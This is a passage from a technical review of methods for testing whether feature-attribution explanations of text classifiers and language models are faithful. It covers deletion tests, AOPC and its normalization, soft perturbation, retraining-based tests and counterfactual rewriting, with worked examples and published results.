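Let sensitivity be the probability of recognizing a model whose output falls, and specificity the probability of recognizing one whose output rises, each for the least favorable model of its kind. Then any rule that uses only the scores satisfies

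$$\text{specificity}\le 1-\text{sensitivity}$$

A coin flip achieves 0.5 for both, so no rule can guarantee a better result than guessing.

In a model with one feature, completeness fixes the feature's score as the output at the current value minus the output at the baseline. If two models both output 0.90 at the current value and 0.50 at the baseline, the feature's score is 0.40 in both, even if a small increase in the feature would raise one model's output and lower the other's. The score therefore doesn't determine how the output responds to small changes in the feature. Linearity extends this argument to models with many features.

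The theorem concerns what users can infer from complete and linear scores, though Sarpong and Commey summarize it more broadly, as showing that no attribution method can meet a small set of reasonable requirements. The theorem is a worst-case result over a whole class of models, so the scores may still be informative for a particular trained network. Bilodeau and colleagues therefore ran experiments on five tabular and three image datasets. SHAP and Integrated Gradients were close to random guessing in almost all of these experiments. Plain gradients, LIME and a smoothed gradient method sometimes did much better on the tabular data, but no method did well on the images.

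None of the experiments used text, where the theorem applies less directly. If a word can only be present or absent, it has no range of nearby values. But a user may also want to know what would happen if "good" became "decent". A score that compares "good" with a blank doesn't show this, for much the same reason as in the one-feature example. Bilodeau and colleagues expect their proof to extend to discrete inputs with more than a few possible values.

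Despite the theorem, complete and linear methods identify the effects correctly when the model itself is linear, and gradients are reliable for sufficiently small changes. Users can also skip the scores and test the change they care about by running the model on altered inputs. Bilodeau and colleagues calculate that about 20,000 runs are enough to check whether a model is sensitive to small changes in ten features, with no false alarms and a detection rate above 90%. This assumes a limit on how fast the output can change, and the number of runs grows exponentially with the number of features. By contrast, two runs are enough to find out whether replacing one name in a prompt with another changes the probability of a given answer.

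## Deletion tests: comprehensiveness, sufficiency and their corrections

A deletion test removes the text that an explanation ranks highest and measures how much the model's output changes. If the explanation is faithful, the change should be large. The reverse test keeps only the highest-ranked text and checks whether the output stays the same. Most later work builds on the versions of both tests in *ERASER* (DeYoung, Jain and colleagues, 2019), a benchmark of seven text datasets in which people marked the evidence for each label.

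### Comprehensiveness and sufficiency

Let f(x) be the probability that a classifier gives to the class it predicts for the text x, and let R be the set of units that the explanation selects. Then

$$\text{comprehensiveness}=f(x)-f(x\setminus R)\qquad\qquad\text{sufficiency}=f(x)-f(R)$$

Here x∖R is the text without the selected units, and f(R) is the probability when the model receives only those units. High comprehensiveness is good because the model loses confidence without the selected text. Low sufficiency is good because the selected text alone is nearly enough to maintain the model's confidence. Both formulas use the probability of the originally predicted class, even if the altered text makes the model predict another one.

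Attribution scores become a selection once someone chooses a number k and takes the top-k units. In "The film was not good", only "not" and "good" receive scores and the other words stay put, so the four probabilities given earlier are enough to compute both measures:

| Selected | Comprehensiveness | Sufficiency |
|---|---|---|
| "not" | 0.90 − 0.05 = 0.85 | 0.90 − 0.60 = 0.30 |
| "good" | 0.90 − 0.60 = 0.30 | 0.90 − 0.05 = 0.85 |
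| both | 0.90 − 0.50 = 0.40 | 0.90 − 0.90 = 0 |

Occlusion and Shapley values both rank "not" first, and "not" is the better single word on both measures. The first two rows contain the same two values in swapped order because the sufficiency of a selection equals the comprehensiveness of everything it leaves out. Selecting both words gives lower comprehensiveness than selecting "not" alone, so adding a relevant word can make an explanation look worse. Either measure can be negative if the model is more confident about the altered text than about the original.

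Papers use the names comprehensiveness and sufficiency for several different formulas. *Hybrid Attribution Priors for Explainable and Robust Model Training* (2025) divides the fall in probability by the original probability, which would change the 0.85 for "not" to 0.94. *When Explainability Meets Privacy* (2025) describes both measures in terms of the true class, which differs from the predicted class when the model is wrong. Some papers also reverse sufficiency so that higher is better. Numbers from two papers are comparable only if the papers use the same definitions.

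Comprehensiveness and sufficiency also test different claims. As Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026) point out in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, a highlighted set of words can mean that the prediction depends on those words or that those words suffice for it. They prove that the two measures can rank explanations in opposite orders, using a model with four input units. With all four present the output is 1, and adding a unit never lowers it. Three explanations select different pairs of units:

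| Selected units | Comprehensiveness (higher is better) | Sufficiency (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|
| first and second | 0.70 | 0.95 |
| second and third | 0.75 | 0.65 |
| third and fourth | 0.95 | 0.70 |

The explanation that selects the third and fourth units scores best on comprehensiveness, while the one that selects the second and third scores best on sufficiency. The proof also includes infidelity, the squared error when an explanation's scores are used to predict how the output changes. In this example, infidelity is computed by removing one unit at a time. The explanation that selects the first and second units scores best on infidelity, with zero error, because its scores are the occlusion scores, but it ranks last on the other two measures.

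### Redundant evidence

Deletion tests can go wrong when a text contains the same evidence twice. Suppose a classifier gives "The acting was brilliant and the plot gripping" a "positive" probability of 0.95 if at least one of "brilliant" and "gripping" is present, and 0.50 if neither is. A second classifier gives 0.95 only if both are present, and 0.50 otherwise. An explanation that selects only "brilliant" gets these results:

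| Classifier | Comprehensiveness | Sufficiency |
|---|---|---|
| Either word is enough | 0 | 0 |
| Both words are needed | 0.45 | 0.45 |

For the first classifier, removing "brilliant" changes nothing, so its comprehensiveness is no better than that of "the". Sufficiency separates the two words, since "the" alone leaves the probability at 0.50. For the second classifier, "brilliant" alone does no better than "the" alone, and only comprehensiveness shows that it matters. This is a good reason to report both measures.

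Selecting both words solves the problem for both classifiers, with a comprehensiveness of 0.45 and a sufficiency of 0. But this requires a large enough k, and nobody knows in advance how often a document repeats its evidence. If a report states its conclusion in the summary, the body and the final paragraph, the output might not change until all three passages are removed.

Interaction scores can help identify such cases. *Confidence Is Not a Promise* (2026) examines a text classifier with at least one decision that no single-word removal could change. To find out which methods detect redundancy, the researchers inserted invented tokens into Portuguese training data. One token was meant to decide a label alone, two were meant to be interchangeable, and two were meant to decide a label only together. Only the interchangeable pair worked as intended. On that pair, an interaction index based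 on Shapley values identified the type of evidence with an F1 score of 0.901, compared with 0.889 for HEDGE, the span-scoring method described earlier, and 0.300 for a Bayesian model. The experiment supports using interaction scores for redundant evidence, but not for the other two types.

### Averaging over many cutoffs

A result for a single k depends on the choice of k. The area over the perturbation curve, or AOPC, avoids this choice by removing units one after another, highest score first, and averaging the fall in output over all steps:

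$$\text{AOPC}=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\bigl[f(x)-f(x\setminus R_i)\bigr]$$

Here N is the number of units and R_i contains the top i of them. In the film sentence, removing "not" and then "good" gives (0.85 + 0.40)/2 = 0.625. Removing "good" first gives (0.30 + 0.40)/2 = 0.35. The measure comes from image classification. According to Shanklin and colleagues, its inventors replaced small squares of a picture with random pixels.

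To handle texts of different lengths, DeYoung and colleagues remove the top 1%, 5%, 10%, 20% and 50% of tokens instead of removing tokens one by one, and average the results. For sufficiency, they keep these tokens instead of removing them. Averaging gives the most weight to the top of the ranking, since a token in the top 1% is removed or kept at all five steps, while a token ranked just above the middle is removed or kept only at the last. The method suits long texts better than short ones. Examples in one of the ERASER datasets average 16 tokens, so the top 1% and the top 5% are both less than one token and the software has to round. *DocXEval* (2026), a study of models that read documents with text and images, removes chunks that each contain an equal percentage of the units, so every document takes the same number of steps.

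DeYoung and colleagues tested attention, gradients and LIME on classifiers from 2019 or earlier. These are their results for a BERT model with an extra recurrent layer:

| Scores | Film reviews: comprehensiveness | Film reviews: sufficiency | Sentence pairs: comprehensiveness | Sentence pairs: sufficiency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attention | 0.129 | 0.097 | 0.105 | 0.583 |
| Gradient | 0.142 | 0.112 | 0.180 | 0.472 |
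| LIME | 0.187 | 0.093 | 0.437 | 0.389 |
| Random | 0.058 | 0.330 | 0.081 | 0.487 |

LIME had the best result on both measures in six of the seven datasets. Part of its advantage may come from the fact that LIME, like the test, works by removing words. Without the random row, readers could not tell that attention's sufficiency of 0.583 on sentence pairs is worse than that of random scores. Even with this row, it is unclear how close LIME's 0.187 on film reviews is to the best possible result.

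### Comparing models

The best possible AOPC depends on the model. Suppose a text has four tokens, two of which matter, and the model's output falls from 1 to 0 once the remaining tokens no longer support the prediction.

If the model needs both tokens, the best order removes one of them first. The fall is then 1 at all four steps, and AOPC is 1.0. The worst order removes the two irrelevant tokens first, so the falls are 0, 0, 1 and 1, and AOPC is 0.5. If either token suffices, the output falls only once both are gone. The best order gives falls of 0, 1, 1 and 1, and the worst gives 0, 0, 0 and 1.

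| Model | Best order | Worst order | Average of all orders |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both tokens needed | 1.0 | 0.5 | 0.83 |
| Either token suffices | 0.75 | 0.25 | 0.42 |

A random explanation of the first model therefore gets a higher AOPC, on average, than a perfect explanation of the second.

*Normalized AOPC* (Edin, Motzfeldt and colleagues, 2024) shows that the problem arises even without interactions. Its first example is a model that adds four inputs with weights of 0.2, 0.3, 0.1 and 0.4. Ranking the inputs by their true weights gives an AOPC of 0.75. A second model has weights of 0, 0.1, 0.7 and 0.2, and its true ranking gives 0.90. Both explanations are exactly right, but the second model relies mostly on one input, so its output falls sooner.

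Their solution, NAOPC, rescales each result by the lowest and highest AOPC that any removal order achieves for the same model and text:

$$\text{NAOPC}=\frac{\text{AOPC}-\text{AOPC}_{\min}}{\text{AOPC}_{\max}-\text{AOPC}_{\min}}$$

After rescaling, an AOPC of 0.75 becomes 0.5 if both tokens are needed and 1 if either suffices. For sufficiency, Edin and colleagues remove the lowest-scored units first and apply the same rescaling, so a lower score is better. The rescaling can magnify small differences when the order of removal hardly affects the output, because the denominator can then be tiny.

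Edin and colleagues tested eight attribution methods on versions of BERT (2018), DistilBERT, RoBERTa and GPT-2 (all 2019), each trained on one of five datasets. On short Yelp reviews, the highest possible AOPC was around 0.3 for one RoBERTa model and 0.8 for one BERT model, so a score of 0.25 would be close to perfect for the first but poor for the second.

They then checked how far normalization changed the rankings, using Kendall's rank correlation, which is 1 when two rankings are identical:

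| Dataset | Models, comprehensiveness | Methods, comprehensiveness | Models, sufficiency | Methods, sufficiency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yelp | 0.87 | 0.97 | 0.47 | 0.97 |
| SST-2 | 0.89 | 0.90 | 0.43 | 0.92 |
| IMDB | 0.93 | 0.99 | 0.72 | 0.97 |
| SNLI | 0.71 | 0.81 | 1.00 | 0.86 |
| AG-News | 0.25 | 0.90 | 0.67 | 0.83 |

In nine of the ten comparisons, normalization changed the ranking of models more than the ranking of attribution methods. For a single text and model, it cannot change the ranking of methods, because it rescales every method's result in the same way. Small changes in that ranking appear only in averages over many texts, because each text is rescaled using its own limits.

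Plain AOPC is therefore usually good enough for choosing an attribution method for one model, but not for deciding which of two models has more faithful explanations. Edin and colleagues found eleven studies at leading venues that had compared AOPC across models without normalizing it. Some of those studies proposed training methods or architectures meant to make models easier to explain, but a higher AOPC might only mean that the new model relied on fewer words.

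Differences between models remained after normalization. On longer Yelp reviews, the best attribution method had a normalized comprehensiveness of 0.75 for one BERT model and 0.44 for a RoBERTa model trained on the same data. Edin and colleagues suspect that the RoBERTa model fits the simplifying assumptions of attribution methods less well, but did not test this.

The main drawback is the amount of computation. Plain AOPC takes one run of the model per unit. Finding the exact limits by trying every order is impractical beyond about a dozen units, since 12 tokens have 479 million orders. Storing the results for all 4,096 possible texts would avoid repeated runs, because the output depends only on which tokens are missing. For longer texts, Edin and colleagues use beam search, which builds up orders one token at a time and keeps only the B most promising at each step. This takes about B ×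 N² runs for a text of N tokens. With B = 5, a text of 100 tokens needs about 50,000 runs, which took a minute for BERT on one graphics processor. A text of 512 tokens took about ten minutes.

A beam of 5 was enough for four of the datasets, but AG-News needed 1,000, perhaps because several words had to be removed together before the output changed. The limits don't depend on the attribution method, so one search works for every method being compared. But scoring each token of a 5,000-token prompt would take 125 million runs with the smaller beam. Scoring the same prompt as 50 sentences would take 12,500.

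### Soft perturbation

AOPC depends only on the order of the units, not the size of their scores. *Stability Bands for Feature Attribution* (2026) gives an example from a model that predicts prices from tabular data. Three attribution methods ranked the inputs identically, so all three had an AOPC of 0.980, although one spread its scores less evenly than the others.

Zhao and Aletras (2023), in *Incorporating Attribution Importance for Improving Faithfulness Metrics*, propose tests that use the scores themselves. They also wanted to avoid deleting whole words, because that produces text unlike anything the model was trained on. Their method, soft perturbation, randomly sets part of every token's embedding to zero. For a token with a score of 0.9, the sufficiency test keeps each number in the embedding with a probability of 0.9, and the comprehensiveness test keeps each with a probability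 of 0.1. Because the method perturbs every token, there is no k to choose.

Let x⁺ be the text after keeping embeddings in proportion to their scores, x⁻ the text after removing them in proportion to their scores, and 0 an input of all zeros. If negative falls count as zero, the two measures are

$$\text{Soft-NC}=\frac{f(x)-f(x^-)}{f(x)-f(0)}\qquad\qquad\text{Soft-NS}=1-\frac{f(x)-f(x^+)}{f(x)-f(0)}$$

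The names stand for normalized comprehensiveness and normalized sufficiency, and higher is better for both. The normalization is simpler than NAOPC's because it uses a single blank input instead of searching for the best and worst orders, but it doesn't limit the result to 1. In the film sentence, removing "not" lowers the output by 0.85, while removing both words lowers it by only 0.40. An ordinary deletion of "not" would therefore score 0.85/0.40, or about 2.1.

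To find out whether the soft tests are better, Zhao and Aletras measured how often each test preferred the scores of a real attribution method to random scores. They used five attribution methods and four datasets, with classifiers of the BERT family from 2018 and 2019:

| Measure | Deleting whole tokens | Soft perturbation |
|---|---|---|
| Comprehensiveness | 0.394 | 0.529 |
| Sufficiency | 0.349 | 0.462 |

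The improvement is statistically significant, but only Soft-NC scored the real method higher more than half the time, and only slightly more. Ties may explain part of this, because they count as failures and the formulas set every negative fall to zero. The results also varied widely between datasets. On news articles, Soft-NC scored the real method higher 65% of the time and Soft-NS only 29%.

Zhao and Shan (2024), in *ReAGent*, adapted the tests to generative models. One could treat the next token as a class and follow its probability, but with a vocabulary of tens of thousands of tokens, that probability often fell to almost nothing after any perturbation. The test then gave nearly the same result for every explanation. They instead compare the whole distribution over the next token before and after, using the Hellinger distance:

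$$H(P,Q)=\frac{1}{\sqrt2}\sqrt{\sum_{i}\bigl(\sqrt{p_i}-\sqrt{q_i}\bigr)^2}$$

The sum covers every token in the vocabulary. The distance is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions with no token in common. If a model can answer only "negative" or "positive", a fall in the probability of "negative" from 0.90 to 0.60 gives a distance of 0.26, and a fall from 0.90 to 0.05 gives 0.69. The formulas for Soft-NC and Soft-NS stay the same, except that distances replace the falls in probability and Soft-NS cannot go below zero.

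The drawback of this change is that a distance doesn't show whether a probability rose or fell. A rise in the probability of "negative" from 0.90 to 0.99 gives a distance of 0.16, so removing a word that counted against the answer also raises Soft-NC. The distance also includes changes among all the tokens the model did not write, which may have nothing to do with the token being explained.

Zhao and Shan used these measures to evaluate their own attribution method, ReAGent. The method repeatedly replaces random parts of the input with words suggested by RoBERTa and raises the scores of tokens whose replacement makes the output less likely. On six GPT and OPT models from 2019 to 2022, with up to 6.7 billion parameters, ReAGent had the best result in 17 of 18 averages. *Noiser* (2025), which presents another attribution method for language models, uses the same two measures.

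### Keeping the amount of text equal

Huang and Chan (2026), in *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information*, object that soft perturbation rewards attribution methods simply for giving high scores. They describe a version that keeps each whole token with a probability equal to its score and otherwise removes it, so the expected number of tokens kept is the sum of the scores.

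Suppose one method gives four tokens the scores 0.9, 0.6, 0.3 and 0.2, and another gives the squares of these numbers:

| Method | Scores | Expected tokens kept |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.9, 0.6, 0.3, 0.2 | 2.0 |
| B | 0.81, 0.36, 0.09, 0.04 | 1.3 |

The two methods rank the tokens identically, but method A has an advantage on both tests. The sufficiency test gives the model more text under method A, which makes the original output easier to reproduce. The comprehensiveness test removes more text under method A, which tends to change the output more. In the extreme case, a method that gave every token a score of 0.99 would do almost perfectly on both tests, although its scores would not show which tokens matter.

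Huang and Chan found that this matters in practice. They computed the original measures for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct (2024) on IMDB film reviews:

| Scores | Expected tokens kept | Soft-NS | Soft-NC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Value Zeroing | 8 | 0.032 | 0.004 |
| Attention | 17 | 0.052 | 0.004 |
| Integrated Gradients | 18 | 0.089 | 0.005 |
| DeepLIFT | 20 | 0.087 | 0.006 |
| Grad-ELLM | 62 | 0.138 | 0.013 |
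| Random | 80 | 0.132 | 0.005 |

Random scores did better on Soft-NS than every established method in the comparison, apparently because they kept at least four times as many tokens as most of them. (Value Zeroing blanks out one token's internal representation at a time, and Grad-ELLM is Huang and Chan's own method.)

Their correction raises every score to a power α, chosen so that the average score equals a target π:

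$$\frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m}s_i^{\,\alpha}=\pi$$

Here m is the number of tokens. For a target of 0.5, method A needs no change, since its scores already average 0.5. Method B needs α = 1/2, which makes its scores equal to method A's, so the two methods get the same result. Raising the scores to a power never changes the ranking of the tokens. Huang and Chan repeat the test for π from 0.05 to 0.95 and report the area under the curve as π-Soft-NC and π-Soft-NS.

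The correction removes some of the information that soft perturbation was meant to use. Two sets of scores that differ only by a power always tie, even if one describes the model's reliance on each token much more accurately. Scores of exactly zero stay at zero for any positive α, so if a method gives zero to half the tokens, no power can make the test keep more than the other half. Negative scores cannot serve as probabilities until they are converted, and taking absolute values gives a different test from shifting all scores upwards.

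Huang and Chan compared eight attribution methods and random scores on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.3 (both 2024). They used three classification datasets and two in which the model writes free text. These are the averages, with higher values better throughout:

| Scores | Llama, π-Soft-NC | Llama, π-Soft-NS | Mistral, π-Soft-NC | Mistral, π-Soft-NS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-ELLM | **0.919** | 0.487 | **0.520** | 0.454 |
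| DeepLIFT | 0.887 | **0.505** | 0.517 | 0.460 |
| Input × gradient | 0.878 | 0.504 | 0.493 | **0.467** |
| Saliency | 0.878 | 0.500 | 0.490 | **0.467** |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.864 | 0.504 | 0.499 | 0.458 |
| Attention | 0.768 | 0.493 | 0.507 | 0.461 |
| Value Zeroing | 0.766 | 0.495 | 0.516 | 0.463 |
| ReAGent | 0.761 | 0.459 | 0.502 | 0.419 |
| Random | 0.779 | 0.427 | 0.499 | 0.365 |

Grad-ELLM, which combines gradients with the similarities that underlie attention, had the best average comprehensiveness on both models. No method dominated on sufficiency, where the top six or seven were within about 0.02 of each other and Grad-ELLM ranked seventh on both models.

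Grad-ELLM's lead on comprehensiveness is fragile. On Llama, it depends on BoolQ, a dataset of yes/no questions. Grad-ELLM scored 2.40 on BoolQ and below 0.8 on every other dataset. Without BoolQ, its average would be about 0.55, slightly behind Value Zeroing, attention and DeepLIFT. On Mistral, it was only 0.021 ahead of random scores. With Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct (2024), Grad-ELLM again came first, with 0.420 against 0.416 for attention.

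Huang and Chan also proposed both the measures and the winning method, as Zhao and Shan had done with ReAGent. Grad-ELLM can combine information from 1, 4, 8, 16 or 32 layers of the model, and Huang and Chan chose the number that scored best on the same two measures for each dataset and model, while most of the other methods ran with default settings. This gives Grad-ELLM an advantage that a new user might not get without such tuning. ReAGent was at a disadvantage because, to save time, Huang and Chan limited it to 32 update steps per run, compared with up to 3,000 in Zhao and Shan's main experiments. Its poor results here are therefore weak evidence of how it performs at full length.

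The ranking also depends on whether the model can redistribute its attention when tokens are removed. A transformer normally shifts that attention to the remaining tokens. Huang and Chan therefore ran a second version of the test in which they froze the attention weights at their values for the original text, so that only the content of the removed tokens was lost. Grad-ELLM stayed first on comprehensiveness for Mistral but dropped to seventh of nine for Llama, where Value Zeroing came first.

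On short film reviews with Llama, most methods beat random scores on sufficiency only when π was between 0.5 and 0.65, and some beat them on comprehensiveness only when π was about 0.6 or higher. Huang and Chan could not tell whether the model needs that much context to do the task or whether the methods rank the wrong tokens highest. Heatmap readers usually look at the few darkest words, and these tests could not distinguish the attribution methods from chance for selections that small.

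## Whether deletion tests can be trusted

Every deletion test relies on the model's output for damaged text. In the film example, the comprehensiveness of "not good" is 0.90 − 0.50 = 0.40, where 0.50 is the classifier's output for the fragment "The film was". This fragment is out-of-distribution, meaning that it is unlike the text in the model's training data, and training on complete reviews doesn't determine the output for it. Another training run might have produced a classifier with the same outputs on every real review but an output of 0.70 for the fragment, and comprehensiveness would then have been 0.20. Deleting words may therefore change the output because it breaks the sentence, even if those words mattered little.

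Comparing an explanation with random removals of the same size helps somewhat, because both damage the text. In tests by Nguyen, attribution rankings beat random ones for 91% of the explained outputs when the test deleted tokens, and for 78% when it began with the tokens removed and restored them. But the comparison doesn't fully correct for this damage, since losing a verb can break a sentence more than losing an adverb. Basu and Chakraborty found that the top-ranked tokens did worse than random ones in 18 of 56 English deletion experiments. Because results also depend on how a test removes text, Shilpika and colleagues advise comparing methods only under identical perturbations.

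### Why unfamiliar text is a problem

Hooker and colleagues argued in 2019 that when an image classifier's performance falls, nobody can tell whether the cause is lost information or the input being unusual. Hase, Xie and Bansal (2021), in *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations*, consider this argument too weak. They say the cause is clear for a single trained model, because removing words changed its output, and a model for which the altered text was familiar would be a different model.

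Hase and colleagues object that people expect an attribution score to reflect what the model learned from its data, but on unfamiliar inputs the output also depends on the model's random starting weights and on training settings unrelated to the evidence. They imagine a BERT model that classifies the sentiment of single words. Replacing the only word with a mask token always gives the same input, which never occurred in the training data for this task. Every score then includes the model's output for that input, which the data did little to determine.

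One proposal is to add damaged text to the training data. For each normal text, the model also trains on a copy that keeps only 5%, 10%, 20% or 50% of the words and has the same label. This lowered accuracy on normal text by 0.7 percentage points on average and raised accuracy on damaged text by up to 22.9 points.

It also changed the results of deletion tests. The table gives some results for BERT (2018), in percentage points. The Anchors method looks for a small set of words that nearly always preserves the prediction. Random search tries many random selections and keeps the one that does best on the test.

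| Dataset and method | Sufficiency, normal training | Sufficiency, with damaged text | Comprehensiveness, normal training | Comprehensiveness, with damaged text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SNLI, LIME | 20.0 | 27.1 | 82.2 | 75.3 |
| SNLI, Anchors | 11.9 | 31.0 | 55.7 | 48.9 |
| SNLI, random search | −1.5 | 15.4 | 87.4 | 84.6 |
| BoolQ, LIME | 2.2 | −1.6 | 52.0 | 36.3 |
| BoolQ, random search | −0.6 | −2.5 | 55.8 | 31.6 |

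Comprehensiveness fell in 39 of the 40 combinations of method and dataset in the main results. Some rankings also changed. On SNLI, for example, Anchors had better sufficiency than LIME for normally trained models but worse for the others.

Hase and colleagues conclude that good scores are easier to get when the text is unfamiliar to the model, because more words can then be found whose removal sends its confidence to 0 or 1. That is plausible, but the new training may also have changed how the models process normal text. A model trained to classify texts from a few remaining words may learn to rely on more of the words, which would lower comprehensiveness for a legitimate reason.

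### Averaging over likely words

Kim, Yi and colleagues (2020), in *Interpretation of NLP models through input marginalization*, keep the original classifier and replace the missing word with something more natural than a blank. BERT suggests words for the gap, and the classifier's outputs for these words are averaged according to BERT's probabilities:

$$f(x_{-i})=\sum_{w}p(w\mid x_{-i})\,f(x_{i\to w})$$

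Here x₋ᵢ is the text without word i, and the last term is the classifier's output when w fills the gap. The attribution score compares the log-odds of this average with the log-odds of the original output.

In "It's also, clearly, great fun", replacing the second comma with a padding token lowers the probability of "positive" from 0.979 to 0.890, which makes the comma look important. Replacing it with "not" would lower the probability to 0.457, but BERT gives "not" a probability of only 0.002 in that position, so "not" lowers the average over possible replacements, weighted by BERT's probabilities, by only about 0.001.

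Input marginalization takes 30,522 runs per token when it averages over BERT's whole vocabulary. Ignoring words with a probability below 1 in 100,000 reduced this to 791 on average and hardly changed the scores. In a test that replaced the highest-scored tokens with words sampled from BERT, input marginalization did better than scoring tokens by replacing them with padding or an "unknown" token.

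Pham, Bui and colleagues (2021), in *Double Trouble*, suspected that this test favored input marginalization because both rely on BERT. They added ordinary occlusion, which deletes the token outright, and ran two versions of the test. The numbers are areas under the curve of the model's confidence as tokens disappear, so lower is better:

| Dataset and method | Test deletes tokens | Test replaces tokens using BERT |
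|---|---|---|
| SST-2, input marginalization | 0.473 | **0.492** |
| SST-2, occlusion | **0.424** | 0.507 |
| e-SNLI, input marginalization | 0.391 | **0.282** |
| e-SNLI, occlusion | **0.251** | 0.333 |

SST-2 contains short texts from film reviews, and e-SNLI is a version of SNLI with human explanations. On both datasets, each method gets the best score on the version of the test that removes words the same way the method does. Ju and colleagues found a similar pattern for other methods.

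A more basic flaw is that highly predictable words get scores near zero. In "a good stepping stone", BERT gives "stepping" a probability of 0.979, so nearly all of the average comes from the original sentence. If we measure the score as a difference in probability, it can't exceed 1 − 0.979 = 0.021, even if the classifier depends entirely on that word. Pham and colleagues gave the classifier's final layer random weights three times, and the scores of such words stayed near zero.

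Input marginalization tests the original model, but its scores also depend on a second model, BERT, which fills the gaps left by removed words. When Kim and colleagues trained BERT further on film reviews, the score of "film" in one example fell from 0.256 to 0.007, although the classifier had not changed. Likely words can also add evidence that the review never contained, as when BERT fills the gap in "The film was ___" with "great". This may be why Hase and colleagues found that accuracy was often more than ten points lower when they averaged over likely words than when they used the least harmful way of removing text.

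### Retraining after each removal

Hooker and colleagues introduced ROAR ("remove and retrain") as a test for images. It removes the highest-scored parts from every training and test example, trains a new model on what remains, and measures that model's accuracy. The new model was trained on text with gaps, so if its accuracy falls further than it does after random removals, the removed parts must have contained useful information.

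*Evaluating the Faithfulness of Importance Measures in NLP* (Madsen, Meade and colleagues, 2021) adapted ROAR to text and fixed a problem with redundant evidence. In "The movie is great. I really liked it", a model might rely only on "great". If a faithful explanation identifies that word and it is removed, the new model can learn to use "liked", and its accuracy stays high. Recursive ROAR computes new attribution scores after each round of removal and retraining, so "liked" should be among the next words removed.

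They summarize the result as the area between the accuracy curves for random and score-based removal, divided by the largest area they consider possible. Suppose accuracy averages 0.80 over all rounds with random removal and 0.70 with score-based removal, and it is 0.50 when every word is masked. The result is (0.80 − 0.70)/(0.80 − 0.50), or 33%. These are some of their results for a recurrent network with attention and for RoBERTa (2019), in percent:

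| Dataset | Recurrent network, gradient | Recurrent network, Integrated Gradients | RoBERTa, gradient | RoBERTa, Integrated Gradients |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IMDB | 3.1 | 32.5 | 25.4 | 35.1 |
| SNLI | 18.7 | −13.9 | 50.7 | 56.7 |
| bAbI-3 | 73.0 | 25.9 | 34.0 | −27.9 |

A negative number means the method did worse than random removal. bAbI-3 is a set of artificial reading puzzles. The best method depended on both the model and the task. Integrated Gradients took about 50 times as much computation as a plain gradient, and Madsen and colleagues conclude that the extra computation was rarely worthwhile.

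Pham and colleagues used the original form of ROAR to compare input marginalization with occlusion. Occlusion was significantly better in one of six comparisons and not significantly different in the other five. For LIME, which removes about half the words at a time, using BERT to fill the gaps improved the results. This suggests that unnatural text is a bigger problem when a method removes many words than when it removes one.

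When a deletion test retrains the model, the deletions can leak the correct label to it. If a method highlights "bad" in negative reviews, the test removes the word from those reviews but may leave it in positive ones, in phrases like "not bad". The new model can then learn that "bad" signals a positive review. Madsen and colleagues argue that such leaks can make an explanation look less faithful than it is, but never more.

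ROAR retrains the model after deleting words, so it does not test the original model. Each new model may use words that the original ignored, and Madsen and colleagues acknowledge that their test evaluates an architecture instead of a specific trained model. ROAR is also impractical for large language models, because testing one attribution method with ten rounds and five random seeds takes about 50 training runs per dataset and architecture.

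### Making masked text familiar

A developer can avoid repeated retraining by training the model once to handle missing words, before anyone tests it. Madsen, Reddy and Chandar (2023), in *Faithfulness Measurable Masked Language Models*, extend the training method of Hase and colleagues to any amount of masking. Half of each training batch is normal text, and in the other half, each text has a random share of its tokens masked, from none to all. Models like BERT and RoBERTa see mask tokens during their original training, but usually only about 15% of the tokens in a text are masked, whereas a deletion test may mask all of them.

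The new training did not lower RoBERTa's accuracy on normal text across 16 datasets, but it took roughly twice as many passes through the data. With every token masked, a normally trained model did worse than always guessing the most common class, while the new models did about as well as that guess. Madsen and colleagues also used a statistical test to compare the models' internal representations of the test inputs with those of randomly masked text. The inputs consistently passed as familiar only after the new training. The test can detect unfamiliar inputs but can't prove that there are none.

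They then masked tokens in order of their scores, recomputing the scores after each round, and measured how much further performance fell than with random masking. These are the results on SST-2, in percentage points:

| Method | Signed scores | Absolute scores |
|---|---|---|
| Occlusion | 51.6 | 16.6 |
| Integrated Gradients | 31.8 | 13.7 |
| Gradient × input | −3.7 | 7.1 |

Madsen and colleagues emphasize that masking-based methods were the most faithful. But for occlusion and Integrated Gradients, keeping the sign of the scores mattered more than the choice between the two methods. Signed scores separate words that support a label from words that count against it, so removing the supporting words first can push the model toward the opposite label. Occlusion also masks tokens in the same way as the test, which gives it an advantage here, as in other deletion tests. Madsen and colleagues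 believe that the new training makes explanations more faithful and easier to test, but they had no valid way to measure faithfulness without that training.

Unless the developer trained the model this way from the start, this approach tests a modified copy of it. The training method also relies on mask tokens, which most generative models lack. Madsen and colleagues suggest adding such tokens to generative models, or telling a chatbot that parts of the text have been redacted, but they tested neither idea.

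### Rewriting the text

In *Counterfactuals As a Means for Evaluating Faithfulness of Attribution Methods*, Kamahi and Yaghoobzadeh (2024) use a second language model to rewrite the words that an attribution method highlights. They trained this editor to fill gaps in a text so that the text fits a given label. In the test, the editor rewrites the 10% of tokens with the highest scores, aiming for the label that the original model considers second most likely. If the prediction doesn't change, the share rises in steps of 10 percentage points, up to 50%. They consider a method more faithful if the editor can change the prediction by rewriting fewer tokens.

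They tested two versions of Gemma-2b (2024), one fine-tuned for each task and one trained to follow general instructions. An altered text counted as out-of-distribution if the model found it less probable than 99% of the original texts. For the instruction-following version on SST-2, these were the percentages of altered texts above that limit:

| How the test alters the text | Tokens chosen by gradient size | Tokens chosen by occlusion | Tokens chosen by SHAP |
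|---|---|---|---|
| Three editor models | 1.4 to 8.3 | 1.3 to 10.9 | 1.7 to 6.4 |
| Deletion | 19.9 | 32.8 | 81.4 |
| Mask token | 94.8 | 93.3 | 98.5 |
| Blocked attention | 80.9 | 62.6 | 74.1 |

Blocking attention leaves the words in place but stops the model from using them. Hase and colleagues had found that blocking attention and mask tokens were the two least harmful options for BERT and RoBERTa, so advice based on those models doesn't carry over to newer ones. For this version of Gemma, the three editors also gave similar rankings of the attribution methods, while the other ways of removing text gave inconsistent rankings.

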